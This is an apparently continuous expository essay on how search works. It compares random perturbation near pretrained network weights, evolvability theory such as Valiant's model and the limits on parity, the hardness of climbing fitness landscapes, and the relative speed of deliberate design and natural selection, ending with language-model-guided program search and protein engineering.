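Gan and Isola reproduced this contrast in a small network that predicts the next value of a curve. Among 1,000 perturbed copies of an untrained network, none could continue a particular straight line well. Some copies could when the network had first been pretrained on waves, lines and other shapes. After pretraining on lines alone, the unperturbed network was already nearly perfect, and guessing could not improve it.

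Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, provide evidence that does not depend on voting. They added one learned vector to each layer of a frozen model and used the same vectors for every input. The vectors can push the model toward a task, but any difference in how it treats two inputs must come from the original weights. Across 18 models and 17 tasks, the vectors raised average accuracy from 62.0 to 74.6 percent. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that can change the model's response to each input separately, reached 74.5 percent. In one typical model, it trained about 200 times as many parameters.

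These abilities appeared at different points in pretraining. After only 9 billion tokens, the added vectors raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy at classifying text from 57 to 86 percent. On science questions, the model with the added vectors did no better than always giving the most common answer until it had read about 105 billion tokens.

Gröger and colleagues then searched at random for copies that answered in a certain style or followed a simple rule. In the models where the search worked at all, it succeeded more often for behaviors that tolerated larger changes to their learned vectors. This fits the idea that a random perturbation succeeds by landing in a region that pretraining has made wide.

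The success of guessing near pretrained weights therefore mainly reflects how much search pretraining has already done. When 64 percent of perturbed copies match the original model, finding one takes only 0.6 bits of selection. Guessing can't show how many bits pretraining supplied, because nobody can guess long enough to measure the success rate p for an untrained language model. Even 3,000 failures in a row would only show, with 95 percent confidence, that p is below about 1 in 1,000, which means that finding a solution takes at least about 10 bits.

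## What can evolution reach in a feasible number of generations?

A population can start far from a solution and still reach it if every small step toward it increases fitness. But there may be too many steps, or the fitness gains may be too small for selection to act on. Theorists use two approaches to try to establish when this happens. Some model evolution as a kind of learning and study which behaviors it can acquire, while others model it as a climb up a fitness landscape and study how long the climb takes. In both approaches, a search counts as feasible if the resources it needs grow no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³, and as infeasible if they grow exponentially, as 2ⁿ does.

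### Valiant's model

A cell has to respond to its circumstances, for instance by making a protein only when certain other proteins are present. Valiant's *Evolvability* (2009) represents the circumstances as n variables, each +1 or −1, and the cell's response as a function r of those variables, whose value is also +1 or −1. An ideal function f gives the best response in every circumstance. The performance of r is the average of f(x)r(x) over the circumstances x, weighted by how often each occurs. It is 1 if the cell always responds correctly, 0 if it is right half the time, and −1 if it is always wrong.

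The organism carries a representation of r, such as a stretch of DNA. Mutation can turn it into any member of a "neighborhood" of variants, which includes r itself. The neighborhood must be small enough for a population to explore, so its size must be polynomial in n and 1/ε, where ε is the acceptable shortfall from perfect performance. Each variant's performance is estimated from a limited number of experiences. A variant is beneficial if its estimate beats that of r by at least a tolerance t, and neutral if it isn't beneficial but its estimate is at most t below that of r. If there are beneficial variants, one of them replaces r, chosen at random in proportion to how often mutation produces it. Otherwise, a neutral variant is chosen, which may be r itself.

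A class of ideal functions is evolvable over a given distribution of circumstances if some choice of representation, neighborhood and tolerance works for every function in the class. With that choice, evolution must reach a performance above 1 − ε from any starting point, with probability above 1 − ε, in a number of generations and experiences polynomial in n and 1/ε. The tolerance can't be exponentially small, because such a small advantage would not show up in a polynomial number of experiences.

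Selection in this model depends only on total performance, not on which circumstances an organism got wrong. Valiant justifies this by arguing that the relationship between genes and behavior may be extremely complicated, so such details can't guide mutation.

### How a simple rule evolves

Valiant proves that monotone conjunctions are evolvable when all circumstances are equally common. These are rules such as "make the protein only if x₁, x₂ and x₃ are all present." A mutation adds a variable to the rule, removes one, or swaps one for another. If x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the variables in the ideal rule and the cell starts by making the protein all the time, one possible run is:

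| Make the protein if these are present | Share of circumstances wrong | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| (always) | 7/8 | −0.75 |
| x₄ | 1/2 | 0 |
| x₁, x₄ | 1/4 | 0.5 |
| x₁, x₂, x₄ | 1/8 | 0.75 |
| x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄ | 1/16 | 0.875 |
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | 0 | 1 |

The first mutation adds x₄, a variable that is not in the ideal rule. It still helps, because the cell was making the protein far too often and any extra condition makes it do so less often. Once the rule contains all three correct variables, the only beneficial mutation left is to remove x₄.

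The general proof limits rules to about log₂(n/ε) variables, plus a constant. A longer rule is almost never satisfied, so dropping a variable from it hardly changes performance and counts as neutral. Within the limit, every mutation either improves performance by at least an amount of order (ε/n)² or does not improve it at all, and a tolerance of half that amount separates the two cases. As long as a correct variable is missing, some beneficial mutation brings it in, and no beneficial mutation removes a correct one. The proof needs on the order of n² variants per generation and n log(n/ε) generations. A later analysis reduced the number of generations to the order of log(1/ε), regardless of n. *On the Evolvability of Monotone Conjunctions with an Evolutionary Mutation Mechanism* (Diochnos, 2021) reports that the same mutations also work when every variable is independently present with some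 other fixed probability.

A polynomial bound can still be too large to be practical. Valiant's proof uses about (n/ε)⁶ experiences to score each variant. For 100 variables and an ε of 0.01, that is 10²⁴ experiences, ignoring constants. The proof shows only that this many are enough, so far fewer might do.

The proof also fails if a rule can require some variables to be absent. A long rule with the wrong requirements is almost never satisfied. Since a negative response is correct in nearly every circumstance, the rule performs well, and small changes may not improve it. Valiant shows that this problem does not arise if evolution always starts from the empty rule.

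### Why parity is out of reach

Vitaly Feldman proved in 2008 that evolution in Valiant's model is equivalent to learning by correlational statistical queries, as Kanade (2011) recounts in *Computational Bottlenecks for Evolvability*. In this kind of learning, the learner can propose any function φ and receive the average of φ(x)f(x), accurate to within a set tolerance.

*Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020) notes that one half of the proof is immediate because performance is itself a correlation with f. For the other half, Feldman designed organisms that carry a record of earlier answers. A mutation mixes a little of φ into the organism's behavior, and whether selection favors the mutation shows whether φ correlates strongly enough with f. *Evolution with Drifting Targets* (2010) shows that the equivalence still holds if the ideal function changes slowly.

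Organisms that simulate a learning algorithm this way are not very plausible biologically. Valiant's model lets mutation be any efficient randomized procedure, so a proof that something can evolve may depend on mutations that no real genome undergoes. Proofs that something can't evolve don't have this problem, because they cover every efficient form of mutation.

Parity functions are the standard example of something evolution can't reach in a feasible number of generations. The correct response is +1 when an odd number of the variables in a hidden subset are +1, and -1 otherwise. Suppose an organism has the right subset except for one missing variable. Flipping that variable always changes the correct response but never the organism's, so the organism is right exactly half the time and its performance is 0. An organism whose subset is entirely wrong also scores 0, so selection can't favor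 the one that is closer.

More complicated guesses don't help much. When all circumstances are equally common, the squares of any function's correlations with the 2ⁿ parity functions add up to 1, so any one function can have a correlation of 0.001 or more with at most a million of them. With 100 variables there are about 10³⁰ parity functions. If selection can't detect correlations below 0.001, each test rules out at most a million possibilities, and finding the right one takes on the order of 10²⁴ tests.

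A learner that sees individual examples can solve the same problem easily. Each circumstance, together with its correct response, gives a linear equation about which variables belong to the subset. For 100 variables, about 110 random examples almost always determine the subset, and Gaussian elimination solves the equations. A population goes through far more than 110 experiences, but adding them up into a single score loses the information needed to identify the subset.

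Valiant concedes that parity may look biologically unnatural and writes that his theory predicts this. That is weak confirmation, since few biologists would have expected cells to compute the parity of 50 proteins anyway. A more relevant limit applies to linear separators, which respond when a weighted sum of the inputs passes a threshold. Kanade reports that Feldman proved they can't evolve to a performance even noticeably above 0 if the method has to work for every distribution of circumstances. But this result depends on all-or-nothing responses. If organisms can respond by degrees and larger errors carry disproportionately larger penalties, separators with a clear margin between the two answers can evolve under any distribution. Feldman (2010), in *A Complete Characterization of Statistical Query Learning with Applications to Evolvability*, also found a large class of evolution algorithms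 that use squared error.

### Recombination and intermediate targets

In Valiant's basic model, one representation survives each generation, so improvements come one after another. In another paper from 2011, *Evolution with Recombination*, Kanade let organisms combine their genes. He proved that this can greatly reduce the number of generations, though it requires a larger population. The gain comes from queries that don't depend on one another's answers. For the conjunctions above, each variable in the ideal rule correlates with the correct response, and no other variable does. Different organisms can test different variables at the same time, and recombination can then combine the successful variables in one organism.

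Recombination speeds up evolution, but not enough to reach parity in a feasible number of generations. A series of targets can make parity feasible. Suppose the environment first rewards the correct response to x₁ alone, then the parity of x₁ and x₂, then the parity of x₁, x₂ and x₃. At each stage there are fewer than n variables to try, and adding the right one raises performance from 0 to 1. A parity of 50 variables would take only 50 stages. However, this requires every intermediate parity to be useful in its own right.

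Valiant calls this process "evolvable target pursuit" and thinks it underlies biological evolution as a whole. It would let complicated structures evolve in layers, each using the outputs of the previous one. He also suggests it explains why organisms are modular, since each stage can add only a fairly simple function. But the theory does not predict which targets an environment will present, so by itself it can't predict how complicated an organism will become.

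### When gradient descent can do more

A gradient is also an average over examples. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, show that whether gradient descent has the same limits depends on how precisely the computer calculates this average. They consider stochastic gradient descent with b fresh examples per step. Each entry of the gradient lies between −1 and 1, and the computer rounds it to a multiple of ρ.

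If b is much larger than log n/ρ², the sampling error is smaller than the rounding error. The gradient is then only an average over the whole distribution, accurate to about ρ, which is what a statistical query returns. In this regime, gradient descent can't learn parity efficiently either. If bρ is below 1/8, however, gradient descent can match any learning algorithm that works from individual examples, because one example among b can change the average by about 1/b and the rounding is fine enough to preserve that change. With ρ = 1/1,024, batches of fewer than 128 examples are small enough, while the first regime begins well above a million. The theorems don't cover the range in between. Using the same m examples at every step also works if ρ is below 1/(8m), so doubling the batch takes only one more bit of precision.

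This result concerns what some network could learn. Abbe and colleagues prove it by designing one whose gradients carry out the steps of the learning algorithm they want to imitate. A network designed this way to solve linear equations could learn parity, but that is no reason to expect an ordinary network to learn it from ordinary starting weights.

Even with coarse gradients, gradient descent can learn some things that evolution can't in Valiant's model. Abbe and colleagues prove that gradient descent can imitate any algorithm that learns from general statistical queries, which can be about the inputs alone as well as about correlations with the correct response. Such queries are enough to learn linear separators under any distribution. If the learner already knows the distribution, queries about the inputs alone add nothing, because it can work out the answers itself.

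### Twenty thousand genes in parallel

Valiant's theory leaves open how long real organisms would take. In *There's plenty of time for evolution*, Wilf and Ewens (2010) give a simple estimate in reply to the claim that evolution has not had enough time. They imagine a genome of 20,000 genes that each need replacing with a better version. In every round, each unimproved gene has a 1 in 40 chance of improving, and improved genes stay improved. This is the frozen-letter version of Dawkins's weasel program with a longer phrase and a larger alphabet.

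With L genes and a chance of 1/K, the average number of rounds until the last gene improves is close to

(ln L + 0.577)/ln(K/(K − 1)) + 1/2.

Wilf and Ewens use only the ln L term in their example, which gives about 390 rounds. The full formula gives about 414. If all the genes had to improve in the same round, it would take 40²⁰'⁰⁰⁰ rounds, or about 10³²'⁰⁴¹. (They print 10³⁴'⁰⁴⁰, apparently a slip.)

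The figure of 40 for K comes from human mutation rates. A newborn has an estimated five new mutations in genes or regulatory regions, so a million births a year produce about 250 per gene. If one in 10,000 is favorable, each gene has about a 1 in 40 chance of a favorable mutation each year. But a mutation with a 1 percent advantage has only about a 2 percent chance of spreading, which raises K to 2,000 and, with one round per year, the total to about 21,000 years. The time each mutation takes to spread would add to this. Evolution has had far longer, so the conclusion does not depend on the exact value of K.

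The model's result depends on the genes being independent. It assumes that a better version of one gene is better whatever the other genes are, and that thousands of improvements can spread at once without interfering with one another. Sexual recombination helps improvements spread together, but it doesn't ensure that a gene's benefit is independent of the other genes.

### Finding the bottom of the slope

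*The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* (Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues, 2014) gives a much less favorable result for a population searching for a DNA sequence with a new function. On many fitness landscapes, the time needed to find such a sequence grows exponentially with its length, even if selection guides the population toward it from a considerable distance.

The problem is getting close enough to the target for selection to begin. Where selection makes no difference, a mutation at a correct site always makes it wrong, while a mutation at a wrong site corrects it only one time in three. Drift therefore keeps about three quarters of the sites wrong. Suppose the target has 1,000 sites and fitness rises steadily once half of them are right. Even though this slope is very broad, only about one random sequence in 10⁶⁴ lies on it. In the model of Wilf and Ewens, reaching the same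 target would take about 27 rounds, because selection preserves every correct site from the start.

Chatterjee and colleagues also identify a process that shortens the search, which they call regeneration. Gene duplication can keep producing fresh copies of an existing gene that is only a few changes away from the target. Most copies drift away from the target, but new ones keep starting from the original sequence. If the gene has 1,000 sites and is two changes away, a copy's first two mutations are the right ones about once in 4.5 million tries. The expected time is then polynomial in the length of the sequence, with an exponent that grows with the number of changes needed. New functions should therefore evolve mostly from genes that already nearly perform them.

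### Climbs that take too long

Biologists have long known that a population can get stuck on a local peak, a genotype fitter than all its neighbors but not the fittest of all. Kaznatcheev (2019), in *Computational Complexity as an Ultimate Constraint on Evolution*, points out that on what he calls hard landscapes, a population already on a slope takes infeasibly long to reach even a local peak.

The cause is epistasis, meaning that the effect of a mutation depends on the other genes. Take an organism with four genes, a, b, c and d, each in an old form (0) or a new one (1). If c and d are both new, fitness is 20, minus 2 for each of a and b that is new. Otherwise fitness is 10, plus 2 for each of a and b that is new, plus 1 if c is new, and minus 1 if d is new. If the fittest single mutant always takes over, a population that starts with four old genes evolves as follows:

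| Genotype (a, b, c, d) | Fitness |
|---|---|
| 0000 | 10 |
| 1000 | 12 |
| 1100 | 14 |
| 1110 | 15 |
| 1111 | 16 |
| 0111 | 18 |
| 0011 | 20 |

The population acquires the new forms of a and b and later reverts both, so it takes six steps to reach a peak only two mutations from the start. Fitness also rises along a direct route through 0010, but the population doesn't take it because the first step gains only 1 point, while changing a or b gains 2.

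*Simulating Evolution on Fitness Landscapes represented by Valued Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2019) describes Kaznatcheev's way of extending this pattern. Adding two genes turns a climb of k steps into one of 2(k + 1) steps, because the population climbs the old landscape, changes the two new genes, and then undoes the whole earlier climb. The climb takes 2,046 steps with 20 genes and about 2 × 10¹⁵ with 100. These landscapes are "semismooth", meaning they have a single peak and a short ascent to it from every starting point.

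In the four-gene example, a population that sometimes took a smaller gain could find the short route, but some landscapes have no short route. Kaznatcheev (2013) showed this in *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* using the NK model, a standard model of rugged landscapes in which each of N genes contributes an amount to fitness that depends on its own form and on K other genes. When K is 2 or more, some of these landscapes have starting points from which every uphill path is exponentially long.

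He also proved that finding a local peak in the NK model is complete for PLS, or polynomial local search. This is the class of problems where the goal is to find a candidate that no neighbor improves on, and where one can quickly check whether a candidate qualifies. "Complete" means that an efficient method for this problem would yield efficient methods for every problem in the class. Most researchers believe no such method exists. If they are right, no process, even one that can go downhill or make large jumps, can quickly find a local peak on every NK landscape.

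Later papers examine how complex the interactions between genes must be for climbs to become exponentially long. The interactions can be drawn as a graph, with a line between every two genes that interact, and pathwidth measures how far this graph is from a simple chain. *Steepest ascent can be exponential in bounded treewidth problems* (2019) shows that climbs can be exponentially long on graphs of bounded treewidth, a related measure, and *Exponential Steepest Ascent from Valued Constraint Graphs of Pathwidth Four* (2024) shows the same for pathwidth four. Both results apply when the population always takes the fittest mutant. *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three* (2026) extends the result to every uphill path, on graphs of pathwidth three.

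These graphs are simple enough that a program given the list of gene interactions can find the best genotype efficiently, by working along the graph and tracking only a few genes at a time. So a landscape can be hard for any process that only moves to fitter genotypes, even though a program that uses the interactions can solve it easily.

Smooth landscapes, where each mutation is either always good or always bad, are at the other extreme. *When is local search both effective and efficient?* (2024) notes that every local search quickly finds the peak of such a landscape. Wilf and Ewens's landscape is smooth, which is why their estimate is so low.

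### The same problem for gradient descent

Gradient descent can be slow to reach a stopping point too. *The Complexity of Gradient Descent* (2020) considers functions on a bounded region with flat sides, such as a square. Gradient descent stops where the slope is zero or where the only way down leads out of the region. Finding such a point is in PLS because the loss can't improve locally there. It is also in PPAD, a class that includes many problems about fixed points and equilibria, because the update leaves the point where it is. The paper proves that finding a stopping point is as hard as any problem that belongs to both classes.

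*When is local search both effective and efficient?* shows that finding the peak of a semismooth landscape is also in both classes. An efficient general method for finding where gradient descent stops would therefore give an efficient way to find those peaks too.

The hardness result is about finding stopping points to many digits of accuracy. If the largest curvature λ is 1, the earlier bound of |g|²/(2λ) means that each gradient step lowers the loss by at least 0.00005 while the slope is above 0.01. If the loss can fall by at most 1, gradient descent without boundaries reaches that slope within 20,000 steps, whatever the number of parameters. Reaching a slope of 10⁻¹⁰ could take up to 2 × 10²⁰ steps. People who train neural networks rarely need a slope anywhere near that small, so the result places little practical limit on training.

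### Worst cases and natural landscapes

A similar argument limits how much long climbs matter in biology. If each of the 2,046 steps in the 20-gene example raised fitness by 1 percent, the total increase would be about 700-million-fold, so in much longer climbs the average gain per step has to be tiny. Selection can't reliably favor a mutation whose advantage is much smaller than one divided by the population size, because chance has a larger effect. A real population on a hard landscape would soon run out of improvements large enough for selection to favor reliably, before reaching a peak.

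In Kaznatcheev's view, the absence of a final peak lets evolution remain open-ended even when the environment never changes. He argues that on hard landscapes the advantage of new mutations must decline more slowly than exponentially, following a power law. Long-running experiments with bacteria have found fitness growing in roughly this way. However, they don't show that the bacteria are on a hard landscape, because the same pattern would appear if each beneficial mutation helped less in fitter organisms and competing mutations slowed one another down.

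The hardness proofs show that hard landscapes exist, not that they are common. On landscapes like the one in Tom English's simulation, where each genotype's fitness is unrelated to the others, climbs end too soon rather than taking too long. Each step moves to a random fitter mutant, which on average halves the share of genotypes that are fitter still. With 1,000 genes, the climb usually ends within about ten steps, on a mediocre peak.

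*The emergence of eukaryotes as an evolutionary algorithmic phase transition* applies another pattern from computer science to the origin of complex cells. In some families of search problems, the time needed rises with size to a maximum, then falls as a different kind of solution takes over. The comparison is suggestive, but, as the paper notes, evolution does not strictly provide solutions to a problem.

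Kaznatcheev proposes candidates for systems with hard landscapes, from single genes to organisms that learn or cooperate, but he calls the frequency of such landscapes in nature "an open empirical question." Direct measurement can answer it only for small numbers of genes. With 40 genes, his construction produces a climb of about 2 million steps, but mapping the whole landscape would require measuring the fitness of about a trillion genotypes.

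## How much faster is deliberate design than natural selection?

A programmer can write a mechanism with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon. If selection had to add the parts one at a time, at about a thousand generations each, a species with 25-year generations, such as humans, would need 2.5 million years, roughly 5 billion times as long as the programmer. Bacteria that divide every hour would need only 11 years, or about 25,000 times as long. The difference between these ratios, a factor of more than 200,000, comes from generation time rather than from how selection searches.

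Yudkowsky gives the example of the programmer in *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences. He argues that selection is slow for reasons biologists can quantify, and that designers avoid most of them.

### What each advantage is worth

If a mutation gives its carriers 1 + s times as many offspring as others, it needs about 2 ln(N)/s generations to spread through a population of N. A mutation with a 3 percent advantage takes 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000. Most such mutations die out instead, because the chance that a new one spreads is 2s, or 6 percent in this case. In a population of a million with one copying error per 100 million bases, a particular mutation arises about once every hundred generations. If it has the same 3 percent advantage, the average wait for a copy that will spread is about 1,700 generations, longer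 than the 920 generations it then takes to spread.

The variant takes about 77 million lives to spread through the smaller population. A statistician comparing two groups of organisms by offspring alone would need about 35,000 lives to detect a 3 percent difference reliably, so selection uses about 2,000 times as many. But the same 77 million lives also test every other variant in the population, so the waste per variant is much smaller. An engineer usually needs fewer trials than either, because engineers can measure something less noisy than offspring, such as fuel consumption.

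Designers can also change several parts at once. In the essay's example, a mutation B gives a 5 percent advantage, but only to organisms that already have mutation A. While 1 percent of the population has A, B's average advantage is 0.05 percent and its chance of spreading is 0.1 percent. B therefore has little chance of spreading until A is common, and any part that depends on B has little chance until B is common too.

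The wait is much longer if A is useless by itself. Suppose B is lethal without A, each mutation occurs in one birth in 100 million, and the population is a million. In the first row below, B adds a further 3 percent to A's advantage. In the others, A and B together give a 3 percent advantage. Standard approximations give these average waits:

| Effect of A alone | Generations | Births |
|---|---|---|
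| Raises fitness by 3 percent | about 5,000 | 5 billion |
| None | about 3 million | 3 trillion |
| Lowers fitness by 1 percent | about 1.7 billion | 1.7 quadrillion |

In the last row, a family of organisms with a 1 percent handicap produces about 100 births before it dies out, so B has a one in a million chance of occurring in it, and then a 6 percent chance of spreading. A new such family starts about once every hundred generations. A designer who knows that A and B work together can build both into one prototype. The table overstates design's general advantage, however, because it gives the wait for one particular pair. If a thousand pairs would serve equally well, the wait for the first of them is about a thousand times shorter.

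Prediction reduces the number of designs that have to be built and tested, because a designer can reject bad ones first. Suppose one design in a million works, and a designer using calculations approves 90 percent of the designs that work and 0.1 percent of those that don't. About one approved design in 1,100 works, so testing only approved designs takes about 900 times fewer tests. The saving is roughly the ratio of the two approval rates, 90 to 0.1, so it depends mostly on how rarely the designer approves a design that fails. The designer still has to run the calculations on about 1.1 million designs to find one that works, so prediction helps only if calculating takes much less effort than building.

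Reusing solutions saves less. A machine with 100 sockets and ten possible parts for each takes up to 1,000 tests if each socket can be tested separately. If the sockets fall into five kinds and every socket of a kind needs the same part, it takes up to 50. Selection also reuses solutions, since genomes duplicate genes and build repeated structures such as vertebrae from shared instructions. But it is much worse at sharing them between species. A programmer can post code for anyone to use, while a fox cannot acquire a snake's venom. This limit applies mainly to animals, since bacteria do exchange genes across species.

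Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, concludes that a problem should be no harder for engineers than it was for selection, although selection has had a long head start. His example is the freely rotating wheel, which evolution has produced only a handful of times, including in the molecule that makes most of a cell's chemical fuel. Wheels rarely evolve because half a wheel is little use to an animal, whereas an engineer can imagine the whole wheel and build it.

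This argument is convincing where engineers can predict what a design will do. Otherwise they must use trial and error, and few laboratories can run a million trials per generation. In protein design, for example, the outcome depends heavily on how good the predictions are.

### Artifacts and organisms compared

Speed of development and quality of the result are separate questions, and the measurements mostly concern quality. AI Impacts (2020), a project that researches the future of AI, compared the energy efficiency of two animals and ten flying machines. These are some of its central estimates:

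| Flyer | Mass × distance per unit of energy (kg·m/J) | Distance per unit of energy (m/kJ) |
|---|---|---|
| Monarch butterfly | 0.21 | 350,000 |
| Wandering albatross | 2.2 | 240 |
| Wright Flyer | 0.042 | 0.13 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 0.61 | 0.0021 |
| Airbus Zephyr S | 112 | 1,490 |

The butterfly travels about 170 million times as far per kilojoule as the 747, but mainly because it weighs only 0.6 grams. Per kilogram carried, the 747 is about three times as efficient. The butterfly figures are very rough. AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of monarch butterfly flight* describes them as based on "confusing information from a small number of papers."

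*flights of wonder*, a post announcing the results, reported that evolution had mostly won. AI Impacts changed its conclusion on the mass measure in 2022, after adding the Zephyr, a solar-powered drone that appears to be 50 times as efficient as the albatross. But *Energy efficiency of Airbus Zephyr S* (AI Impacts, 2022) divides the distance of a 26-day flight by the energy in a single battery charge, leaving out the sunlight that recharged the battery and powered the motors by day.

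Physics also rules out the figure of 112 for the Zephyr. In steady, level flight, mass times distance per unit of energy equals the glide ratio times the propulsion efficiency, divided by the strength of gravity. *A Simple Approach to the Energy Cost of Flying*, a physics page from the University of British Columbia, uses a glide ratio of 18 and an engine efficiency of 35 percent for a jet airliner. These values give 0.64, close to the estimate for the 747. To reach 112, the Zephyr would need a glide ratio of about 1,100 even with perfect motors, while the best sailplanes manage about 70. If it used one full charge every night, its score would be at most 4.3, and counting the energy used by day would lower it further.

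The albatross has a similar advantage. If its muscles are about 25% efficient, a score of 2.2 implies a glide ratio of nearly 90, roughly four times what an albatross can achieve. The rest comes from the wind, which AI Impacts did not count as energy used. Without the advantage from sunlight and wind, neither evolution nor deliberate design has a clear lead.

The difference in speed of development is much less ambiguous. Aircraft efficiency per kilogram rose about 15-fold between the Wright Flyer of 1903 and the 747-400, which entered service in 1989. Birds have been flying for roughly 150 million years.

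Engineers have more clearly outdone evolution at storing solar energy. *Comparing Photosynthetic and Photovoltaic Efficiencies and Recognizing the Potential for Improvement* (Blankenship, Tiede and Barber, 2011) compares plants with solar panels used to split water into hydrogen and oxygen, so that both store energy in chemical form. Over a year, the panels store about 10 to 11 percent of the solar energy that reaches them, while crops seldom store more than 1 percent. During rapid growth, plants reach 3.5 to 4.3 percent.

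Some of the plants' losses seem to come from a search that could not start over. Photosynthesis uses two light-absorbing systems in series that compete for the same part of the spectrum, which cuts efficiency nearly in half. Blankenship and colleagues suggest that plants inherited some of their chemistry from ancestors that did not use light. But selection favored reproduction, not energy stored per square meter, so the comparison measures plants on a task they did not evolve for.

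It also leaves out how the collector is built. Some water plants double their mass in about half a day, whereas a solar installation at 2017 prices needed about 4,000 days of sunshine to produce electricity worth its cost. No solar panel can copy itself, repair a crack, or assemble itself from air and water. Yudkowsky concedes that engineers cannot build a self-replicating system the size of a butterfly.

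Organisms do better than artifacts in the comparisons compiled for Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report, which estimates the computation needed for human-level AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* explains that the comparisons were made because designers might use computation better or worse than evolution did. Artifacts typically needed an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy or mass as their biological counterparts for the same performance, and the gap in manufacturing costs was larger by a further factor of 100 to 10,000.

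These are rough estimates, and at least one is probably too favorable to evolution. The dialysis comparison puts a machine's average power at about 170 watts and a pair of kidneys' at half a watt, a guess based on the kidneys' share of body weight. But kidneys are unusually active and use six or seven watts, so the gap is closer to 25-fold than 340-fold. The comparison of brains with computer chips used a chip from 2017, and newer ones do several times as many operations per joule. The finding that organisms are far cheaper to manufacture seems more secure because those gaps are so large.

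AI Impacts' *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions* lists about thirty problems for a wider study, from jumping to pumping blood. Even that study would cover only problems that both evolution and engineers have solved, so it would leave out engineers' radio and nuclear power and organisms' ability to grow from an egg.

### Does design deserve the credit?

The psychologist Donald Campbell argued in *Blind Variation and Selective Retention in Creative Thought as in Other Knowledge Processes* (1960) that thinking is itself a process of variation and selection. People try out ideas without knowing which will work, and any shortcuts they use come from earlier trials. If he is right, design differs from natural selection in where the trials take place. An engineer can reject 999 ideas on paper and build only the thousandth. Daniel Dennett, in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995),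 accepts a version of Campbell's view and also holds that some products of evolution, including human intelligence, speed up later design.

A more serious objection is that the programmer's afternoon of work depends on centuries of work by other people. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, points out that in most animals, what a generation learns dies with it, whereas humans pass much of it on. Joseph Henrich, in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), argues that people often accumulate techniques without understanding them. In the Colombian Amazon, people scrape, grate and wash bitter manioc over several days to remove its cyanide, although boiling alone would remove the bitter taste and prevent immediate illness. The longer procedure can survive and spread without anyone knowing about cyanide.

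Even if we count all this history as part of the time design takes, design is still much faster than genetic evolution in a species like ours. Yudkowsky dates the start of serious knowledge accumulation to about 400 years ago, or 16 human generations. A mutation with a 3 percent advantage needs 768 generations, or about 19,000 years, to spread through 100,000 people. But this comparison describes the speed of a whole civilization, in which millions of people try things and copy what works. It doesn't show how much of that speed came from foresight, and Henrich's examples suggest that some of it came from selection among traditions.

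Designers have also copied organisms. *Bio-Inspired Drag Reduction, Power Management, and Energy Harvesting* (2025) reviews features of birds and insects that aircraft designers could use, such as the tiny ridges on feathers that reduce drag. When engineers copy such a feature, the search for it happened through evolution and should not be credited to design. But the amount of copying varies a great deal. For example, airliners don't fly by flapping their wings, and engineers took little from leaves when designing silicon solar cells.

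Finally, all these comparisons include only the designs and species that survived. Many aircraft designs failed, and most species that have ever lived are extinct. Leaving out the failures matters little when comparing the best results on each side, but a comparison of speed has to count them, and nobody has done so for either side.

### Language models as a source of mutations

Software offers a cleaner test, because researchers can keep the selection and change only the source of new candidates. *Evolution through Large Models* (2022) did this with a short program that computes parity. The researchers added bugs to a working version and measured how often a single mutation repaired it. With conventional random mutations, the success rate fell exponentially as the number of bugs grew, and no mutation repaired the program when it had five bugs. With mutations from a language model trained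 on programmers' edits, the success rate did not fall much until the fifth bug. The experiment directly measures the advantage of changing several parts at once, although parity is a standard exercise and the model's training data probably included similar programs.

In 2023, Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a larger system, FunSearch, in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. It keeps a collection of programs, prompts a language model with a few of the better ones to write a new one, and scores the result automatically. One problem was to find a large set of points, no three of them on a line, in an eight-dimensional grid with three positions in each dimension. The best known set had 496 points, and FunSearch found one with 512 after sampling on the order of a million programs. The grid has 6,561 points and therefore 2⁶⁵⁶¹ subsets,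 but each program only had to express a rule for choosing points.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, edits whole programs and typically needs thousands of samples. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The textbook method uses 64, and applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice uses 49. A method that Shmuel Winograd published in 1968 also uses 48, but it works only if multiplying the entries in either order gives the same product. AlphaEvolve's method doesn't have this restriction, so it also works when the entries are matrices. It can therefore be applied repeatedly to smaller and smaller blocks of a large matrix, which increases the saving. When the researchers removed the evolutionary loop and repeatedly asked the model to change the original program, the results got worse, so selection contributed something beyond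 the model's proposals.

Sakana AI's ShinkaEvolve (2025) needed even fewer programs on another of AlphaEvolve's problems, packing 26 circles into a square to maximize the sum of their radii. It slightly improved on AlphaEvolve's result with about 150 programs. But each program can run its own numerical optimizer, which may test thousands of arrangements, so the total number of arrangements tried may be far higher than 150.

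The record-setting runs used different problems and language models, so the drop from a million samples to 150 doesn't measure progress in search. They also had no blind-mutation control with the same scoring and budget. The 2026 comparison found that evolution beats plain sampling less often when both use the same number of tokens, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from the language model's proposals rather than the evolutionary loop.

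An informed proposal has to provide more selection to match blind mutation when testing a program takes less computation. For a model with 100 billion parameters, the 23,000 tokens of one OpenEvolve proposal take about 4.6 × 10¹⁵ operations. If testing a program takes a million operations, blind mutation could test 4.6 billion programs with the same computation, so the proposal would have to provide 32 bits of selection to match it. If each test means training a neural network for hours, the proposal adds almost no computation by comparison, and a language model that only doubles the success rate nearly halves the total computation needed.

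## What happens when evolution and model-guided design compete on the same protein?

In protein engineering, testing a candidate takes far more effort than proposing one, so choosing candidates well should help. Engineers can improve proteins by mutation and selection, called directed evolution, or use a statistical model to choose which variants to test. In one simulation with 570 tests per run, the model-guided search found the best variant in 8.2 percent of runs, compared with 4.9 percent for a standard form of directed evolution. In the laboratory, model-guided design has greatly improved an enzyme that no single mutation improved much, but few such projects also ran directed evolution as a control.

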